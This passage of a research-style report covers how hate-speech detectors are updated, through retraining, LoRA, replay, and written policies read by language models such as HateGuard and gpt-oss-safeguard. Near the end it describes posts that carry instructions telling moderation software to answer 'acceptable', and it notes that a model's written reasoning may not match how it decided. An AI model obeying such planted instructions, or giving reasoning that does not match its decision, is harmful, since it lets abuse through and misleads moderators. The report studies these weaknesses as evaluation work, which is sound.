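Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value after training on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is large if small changes to the weight strongly affect the model's predictions on the old data. Moving a weight with an F of 10 away from its old value adds 100 times as much to the penalty as moving one with an F of 0.1 by the same amount. The method works poorly when the new task requires changing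 weights that the old task relies on.

The third defence is to freeze the existing weights and train a small added module. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA

and trains only the narrow matrices B and A. For a matrix of 768 by 768, which has 589,824 weights, matrices of width 8 have 12,288 in total, or about 2% as many. A developer who keeps the old output layer can undo the update by removing the module. While the module is in place, though, it affects every post, so freezing W₀ does not guarantee that the detector keeps its old abilities.

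Recent results for LoRA in language models are discouraging. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that LoRA reduced forgetting by only 12% while reducing learning on the new task by 27%. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), Wu trained a model on seven tasks in a row and found that, with LoRA updates, its internal representations kept moving further from the original. Neither experiment involved a hate speech detector, which has a much smaller output layer than a language model. Developers can also combine the defences. One baseline in *UniMem* (2026) uses LoRA and replaces 10% of each new block of training examples with older ones. The selective updates in Xin and colleagues' *DriftGuard* retrain the output layer along with the LoRA module.

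An update can also erase protection against disguised spellings and word swaps. *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining* (Omar and Mohaisen, 2022) reports that the benefit of training on such attacks fades when a model later trains on different data. The experiment used separate collections of tweets on irony, hate and offensive language, so it tested a change of task more than the passing of time.

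When the labeling rule changes, the detector should forget some of what it learned. Replaying old examples without correcting their labels keeps training it on the old rule, and penalizing changes to its weights makes that rule harder to unlearn.

### Do the experiments resemble real change?

Qian and colleagues used tweets from 42 hate groups that the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, had sorted into 15 ideologies. They trained a model on one ideology after another, with 5,000 tweets for each, to identify which group each tweet came from. The table shows the average F1 after training on all 15 ideologies. Micro F1, unlike macro F1, gives every tweet equal weight.

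| Method | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training without any defence | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| EWC | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Gradient episodic memory | 2.7% | 15.1% |
| Random replay | 3.5% | 15.2% |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 5.1% | 44.6% |
| Training on all 15 at once | 3.6% | 38.6% |

Gradient episodic memory stores old examples and blocks updates that would increase the loss on them. Qian and colleagues' own method stores up to 1,000 representative tweets and penalises changes in the model's internal representations of them. They attribute the weak result of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to the ideologies sharing little vocabulary, which makes replay more effective than protecting old weights. However, using no defence against forgetting gave a slightly higher macro F1 than either EWC or random replay, and even the best method barely recognised most groups.

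Although the experiment is a demanding test of forgetting, it simulates a moderated site poorly. The ideologies were ordered by the date of the first tweet in each set. This gives the sequence some connection to time, but the accounts posted alongside one another for years, and antisemitism did not end when another ideology appeared. The model also never had to distinguish hateful posts from acceptable ones.

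In *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning*, Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2024) built a larger test from 84 tasks, each a yes-or-no label such as "threat", "insult" or "sarcastic" from an existing dataset. They trained a model on 26 of the tasks in sequence, then tested how well it could learn each of the other 58 from 16 examples.

The study's best method for learning tasks in sequence generates a small module for each task and penalises changes to the modules for earlier tasks. After the whole sequence, its average AUC on the 26 tasks was 0.792. The same model scored 0.617 without the penalty and 0.676 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead. A model of the same type trained on all the tasks together scored 0.834.

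The size of the gain depended on the order of the tasks. When Omrani and colleagues shuffled the labels within each dataset, the advantage over the model without a penalty fell from 0.175 to 0.037, and in a completely random order it was 0.074. The benefit for new tasks was even less certain. In the main experiment, the method scored 0.819 on the 58 new tasks, while a model that had learned none of the earlier tasks scored 0.806. In the random order, the version without the penalty scored slightly higher than the version with it (0.815 against 0.809).

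The main sequence ordered the datasets by publication date, which can be years after the posts were written. The website, the definition and the annotators could all change from one dataset to the next. The sequence therefore resembles a company taking on a series of new moderation jobs more than a single site keeping up with changes in its users' language.

Senarath and Purohit divided each of three datasets into five tasks by the kind of people targeted, such as women or refugees. BERT learned the tasks in a random order with a store of 500 examples. The new part of their method makes copies of the stored posts and replaces some words with synonyms and related words from Wiktionary. One version replaces words at random, while the other is meant to match the sense, so that an ambiguous word in a hateful post is replaced according to its hateful meaning. The table gives accuracy after the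 last task, with AUC in brackets.

| Method | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 12.9% (0.610) | 6.7% (0.527) | 11.8% (0.594) |
| Random replay | 64.2% (0.837) | 15.5% (0.549) | 25.7% (0.701) |
| Replay, random swaps | 75.9% (0.856) | 46.2% (0.635) | 43.3% (0.743) |
| Replay, sense-matched swaps | 76.2% (0.858) | 46.7% (0.634) | 43.4% (0.737) |

The accuracy figures overstate how much hate a moderator would miss, because hate against women and hate against refugees counted as different classes. If a model labelled a post as hateful but assigned the wrong target, that counted as an error. The gains in AUC are smaller, especially on Civil Comments.

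Replaying stored posts clearly helped, and so did adding altered copies of them, but matching the word sense made almost no difference. The copies also gave the old tasks more examples in each round of training. Senarath and Purohit did not compare the copies with repeating the stored posts more often, so the benefit may come partly from the extra weight on old material rather than the dictionary. They acknowledge that dividing tasks only by target is unrealistic, since the language used to abuse a single group also changes.

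All three experiments show that training only on new material can badly damage a detector's performance on old material. None of them tested a detector updated monthly on posts from a single site, where much of the vocabulary carries over and the damage may be smaller.

### When an update makes things worse

Labels can arrive too late. The 2016 campaign to use company names as slurs peaked and subsided on 4chan within days, so a monthly update would have missed the burst there. Late labels also create errors if a site treats every unreviewed post as acceptable. If people have posted 100 insults with a new term and moderators have confirmed 30 by the time training starts, counting the other 70 as acceptable would teach the detector that the term is usually harmless. The site can avoid this by leaving those posts out of the training data until someone has reviewed them.

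Reports can also be false. If a hostile group reports hundreds of posts in which gay people call themselves "queer", and the site uses those reports as labels, the retrained detector will flag more posts like them. It is safer to have a moderator read each reported post and decide its label. The number of reports should not decide it, since 500 coordinated reports about 20 posts still leave only 20 posts to judge.

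Some updates raise recall only by flagging more of everything, which lowering the old detector's threshold would also do. To check whether an update has done more than this, developers can set both versions to the same false positive rate on a recent random sample, then compare their recall separately for old and new terms. Silcock and Löwe make a similar check by comparing familiar and omitted groups, because a detector that simply flags more will catch more of both.

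New examples can also teach a classifier false associations. An early version of OpenAI's classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. It also classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues added sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", using the name of a group in the hateful examples and an object such as "black blanket" in the harmless ones. To tell them apart, the classifier had to learn that neither the group's name nor the insult was hateful on its own. These were the synthetic examples that had raised the classifier's score for detecting hate, although some of the bias remained.

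## Updating a detector by changing its instructions and examples

Some detectors need no training to learn a new term. A written-policy model is a language model that judges each post against a policy supplied as text, so a developer can update it by editing that text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input, q, and the output, p, as follows:

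q = instruction + policy + post

p = P_θ(y = 1 | q)

Here p is the probability that the post breaks the policy, and θ is the model's weights. Retraining changes θ, while an edit changes only q. The model can also give reasons for its answer. The paper's sample prompt includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, context that a text-only detector lacks.

If a site that bans ethnic slurs learns that "MTN" is used as an insult, it could add a note to its policy saying that the term can be a slur for Dinka people and should be flagged when the writer means them, but not when the writer means the phone company. The note takes effect with the next post. A cruder note saying only that "MTN" is a slur might lead the model to flag posts by the company's customers too. Even the careful note wouldn't help with a post that consists only of the company's slogan, unless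 the account details show what the writer means.

Palla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-as-Prompt* that changing a detector's written policy lets platforms respond quickly to new risks and changing norms. It also changes who does the work, because the guidelines that policy experts write become part of the software. Previously, engineers had to turn those guidelines into a trained model.

### HateGuard

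An early system of this kind was HateGuard, which Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built for sudden waves of hate after major events. They found that such waves build up, peak and decline. Anti-Asian hashtags peaked in February and March 2020, within weeks of the first news of the virus, which is too soon for most retraining. By their account, Perspective needed at least 20,000 examples of a label before its developers would retrain it. HateGuard starts from 10 to 20 tweets:

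1. Moderators pick out a few tweets at the start of a wave.
2. KeyBERT, a program that extracts key phrases, lists possible targets and insults. A check against WordNet, a dictionary database, tests whether they are new.
3. The program inserts the new targets and insults into a fixed set of questions.
4. GPT-4 answers the questions about each incoming tweet.
5. Tweets that GPT-4 judges hateful go back to step 2 and supply more terms.

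From ten early tweets about masks, the program extracted the target "antimaskers" and the terms "maskhole" and "maskoff". By the end of the build-up, the list had 39 entries. A dictionary check works better for coinages like these than for "snowflake", which has been in dictionaries for centuries. The last step resembles self-training in that a tweet GPT-4 wrongly flags can add a harmless word to the list.

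GPT-4 first checks whether the tweet mentions a group or an individual, and whether it contains derogatory words beyond casual swearing. It then checks whether those words are aimed at the target and whether they incite hate against it, and uses these answers to reach a final verdict. A complaint about a "stupid camera" at Chinese new year mentions a group and contains an insult, but the insult is aimed at the camera. In a tweet with a swear word about the Chinese winning the space race, the word is aimed at the group but doesn't incite hate.

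Vishwamitra and colleagues tested HateGuard on 4,000 labelled tweets about the pandemic, the storming of the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. They compared it with two trained classifiers, BERT and Tweet-NLP, which they retrained each quarter on the previous quarter's tweets. The table combines the results for all three events.

| Quarter | HateGuard, accuracy | BERT, accuracy | Tweet-NLP, accuracy | BERT, recall | Tweet-NLP, recall |
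|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 95% | 74% | 70% | 34% | 23% |
| April–June | 94% | 82% | 83% | 71% | 77% |
| July–September | 94% | 84% | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| October–December | 94% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 80% |

HateGuard's lead was largest before the classifiers had been trained on any tweets from these waves. After one round of retraining on about 900 labelled tweets, BERT's recall doubled and HateGuard's accuracy lead over it fell from 21 points to 12.

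The table leaves out HateGuard's recall because the published figure seems to be an average over the hateful and harmless classes, not the share of hateful tweets it caught. In one set of 64 tweets about masks, the two classifiers' scores imply that 18 were hateful. HateGuard's reported precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.88 are impossible for those 18 tweets alone, but they fit an average over both classes. If the figures are averages, HateGuard caught 14 of the 18 (78%), compared with 61% for Tweet-NLP. Averaging would also explain why Vishwamitra and colleagues say that HateGuard flagged every hateful tweet in a further sample of 1,500 but give its recall as 0.99.

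Part of HateGuard's lead comes from having a prompt similar to the instructions given to the annotators who labeled the data. Both cover a target, derogatory words and whom those words are directed at. Written policies have the advantage that a model can be given the same definition as the annotators, but this is different from keeping up with new language.

The experiment also does not show that the lists of new terms helped. With a single general prompt and no list, GPT-4 was 83–87% accurate across the waves and caught 80–96% of the hateful tweets. HateGuard was 92–96% accurate, but it added both the questions and the terms, and Vishwamitra and colleagues did not test the two separately. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and may already have learned words such as "maskhole" from its training data.

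Newer work suggests that general guidance can help without a list, since Firoozfar and colleagues' taxonomy of disguises helped GPT-5.4 find more coded posts.

### Models built to read a policy

General-purpose language models can read a policy, but developers have also trained models specifically to do so. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, both with downloadable weights. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the general models they were built from and with two other OpenAI systems. In the hardest test, each model judged a text under several policies at once and scored a point only if it was right on every policy.

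| Model | All policies right | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (general model) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

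A model can score 46% on this test and still judge individual policies accurately. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 93% of the time would score about 48%. The special training clearly helped on this test, but much less on the two older sets. All of these models are now at least a year old, and none of the tests measured performance on new slurs.

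OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when explaining a label matters more than speed. Developers usually have too few examples in the first weeks after a new slur appears.

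### Supplying recent examples

Developers can also put labelled posts in the prompt, which helps when a rule is hard to describe but easy to illustrate. A prompt has room for only a few examples, so a retrieval program chooses them separately for each post. It turns the post into an embedding, finds the most similar posts in a store of recent labelled ones, and adds them to the prompt with their labels. Reviewers can add a new example to the store as soon as they label it.

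The choice of examples matters for terms with two meanings. Suppose the store holds 200 posts with "MTN", of which 20 are insults that look just like customers' posts. If the program picks the ten nearest posts, there is a 34% chance that none is an insult, and the model then gets only examples labelled acceptable. Picking the five nearest of each label guarantees that both meanings appear, but an even split may make insults seem more common than they are.

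Stored examples are also easier to remove than examples a model has trained on. After a rule change, a site can delete or relabel the outdated ones, and the change takes effect immediately. If no stored example closely resembles a post, the site can refer the post to a person, as Lu and colleagues' system does.

### Using a large model to retrain a small one

A site that cannot afford to run a large model on every post can use it to update a smaller detector. The site edits the policy, has the large model label a sample of recent posts under the new version, asks people to check some of the labels, and retrains the smaller detector on the labeled posts. After a rule change, the large model can also relabel the old training posts.

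The order of these steps matters because the large model may pass its mistakes on to the small detector if the policy has no note about "MTN". The small detector also has to learn the distinction from text alone, so this method brings back the risks of retraining, including forgetting.

Labelling a sample this way is cheap: Hakimi and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent for each of GPT-5.2's labels. But at that price, labelling 100 billion posts would cost about $108 million, and Facebook and Instagram users write more than 100 billion posts every quarter. A platform with its own models would pay less, but cost is still a reason many sites will keep small detectors for most of their traffic.

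The computing power required also affects which posts a written-policy model assesses. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what its Safety Reasoner assesses, and sometimes runs the Reasoner after the user has received a response. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent OpenAI launches.

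Filtering posts with a small classifier first can undo the benefit of editing the large model's policy. If the site forwards only posts with medium or high scores, the large model never receives the 60 "MTN" insults that the old detector scored 0.03, however good its policy is. A keyword rule that sends every post containing "MTN" to the large model would fix this, and the rule itself would not remove any posts.

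### Someone has to know what to write

Editing a prompt to cover a coded term can help only after somebody has discovered the term. HateGuard depends on moderators to recognise the first tweets of a wave, and it finds later terms in tweets that GPT-4 already flags as hateful. A slur that neither the moderators nor GPT-4 can identify would not be added to the list.

A capable model may need fewer edits to its instructions and examples, because it can often work out from a general rule and the rest of the sentence that an unfamiliar word is an insult. GPT-4's results without a term list support this for openly hostile posts. The argument is weaker when the post doesn't contain the information the model needs, as with insults that read like ordinary talk or the Stormfront acronyms that de Kock, Talat and colleagues asked Llama-3.3 to explain.

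### Does the model follow the policy?

LlamaGuard 3's treatment of reclaimed slurs suggests that a language model's existing concept of hate can outweigh the policy it is given. Making a rule more permissive may therefore have less effect than expected.

Training on many different policies is the obvious remedy, and the higher multi-policy scores of gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that it works to some extent. But OpenAI warns that the models' written reasoning can include language that does not reflect the policy they were given. A moderator therefore cannot be sure that a sensible explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

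Developers could test whether a model follows a written policy by having it classify the same posts under two versions of that policy, such as Meta's from before and after January 2025. Only the older version banned the claim that women should not serve in the military, so a model that flagged this claim under both versions would not be following the text. Accuracy on a single policy cannot reveal this problem, since a model may score well only because the policy agrees with what it had already learned.

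Posts can also contain instructions of their own, such as a line telling the moderation software to answer "acceptable". OpenAI tested whether a user could trick its models into writing a forbidden phrase despite a system message. The larger safeguard model passed 73% of these tests and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general models they came from. The tests used chat instead of moderation, but they suggest that writers can evade a detector that reads instructions in a way that did not work on older classifiers.

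### Small changes in wording

Palla and colleagues warn that language models are sensitive to the structure and format of a prompt, and Melis and colleagues found that rewording definitions had different effects on different models. The model processes the whole prompt each time it classifies a post, so an edit meant to cover one slur can change decisions about unrelated posts.

Averaging over several wordings makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Shubeli and colleagues used ten, which requires the model to produce ten times as many answers. A precaution that takes less computation is to keep a fixed set of labelled posts, run the detector on it before and after each edit, and have people read the posts on which the decision changed. The set has to be large, because an edit that alters one decision in a thousand would often show no change in a test set of 500 posts. On a site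 with 100,000 posts, the same edit would affect 100, as many as there were insults in the "MTN" example.

### When the provider changes the model

A rented model's decisions may change even when the posts and the site's policy stay the same. The best-documented example is Perspective, which scored text without a written policy. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. This cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed a benchmark's toxicity ranking of 37 language models.

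The retraining was justified because slurs and coded language had changed. But a site with a fixed threshold would have seen far fewer flags and might have concluded that its users had become more polite. Pozzobon and colleagues, who did the rescoring for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), recommend that providers number their versions and that benchmark maintainers regularly rescore a fixed control set. A moderated site can run the same check by regularly rescoring the same 1,000 archived posts. If the scores change while the prompt stays the same, the cause is a change in the model rather than in users' behavior.

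Sites can avoid surprise updates by using a fixed version or downloading a model's weights. But a fixed model does not learn new words, so the site has to add more and more of them to the prompt. A provider can also withdraw a rented model. Perspective API was still running in early December 2026, but it closes at the end of the month and offers no direct help with moving to another service. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the company behind the Discourse forum software says its customers instead use a language-model feature that they can adapt to each community. One user who complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough was told to try the current version, several releases newer.

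### Adoption at Meta and the Oversight Board's inquiry

Meta is making the largest known move to language models in moderation. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work of outside contractors over the next few years. Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". The test results it published with this claim cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech or coded language.

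The change has happened faster than that timetable suggests. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review by June, and that the company could save billions of dollars a year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) says that Meta aimed to hand over more than 90% of reviews for some formats by the end of 2026.

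RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. Meta therefore does not rely on instructions alone. But those decisions reflect the rules and vocabulary of their time, and Meta will have fewer new decisions to train on as it employs fewer moderators.

Accounts of the results conflict. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a November Guardian report in which Meta employees say the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all rules and languages can improve while decisions on coded speech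 in a smaller language get worse. Meta's statement gives no separate figures for hate speech.

The Oversight Board welcomed Meta's plan in March but asked for more evidence. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) say that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to hold regular audits of the models' actual performance.

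Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a wider inquiry that the Board opened on 1 October 2026. The inquiry will produce guidance for the whole industry, based partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board asked the public how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, how well the models handle less common languages and video, and how outsiders can test them. In its submission, CyberWell asked the Board to consider usernames, comments and audio as well as posts, since a model cannot apply a policy to material it never receives. By early December the Board had not published its findings.
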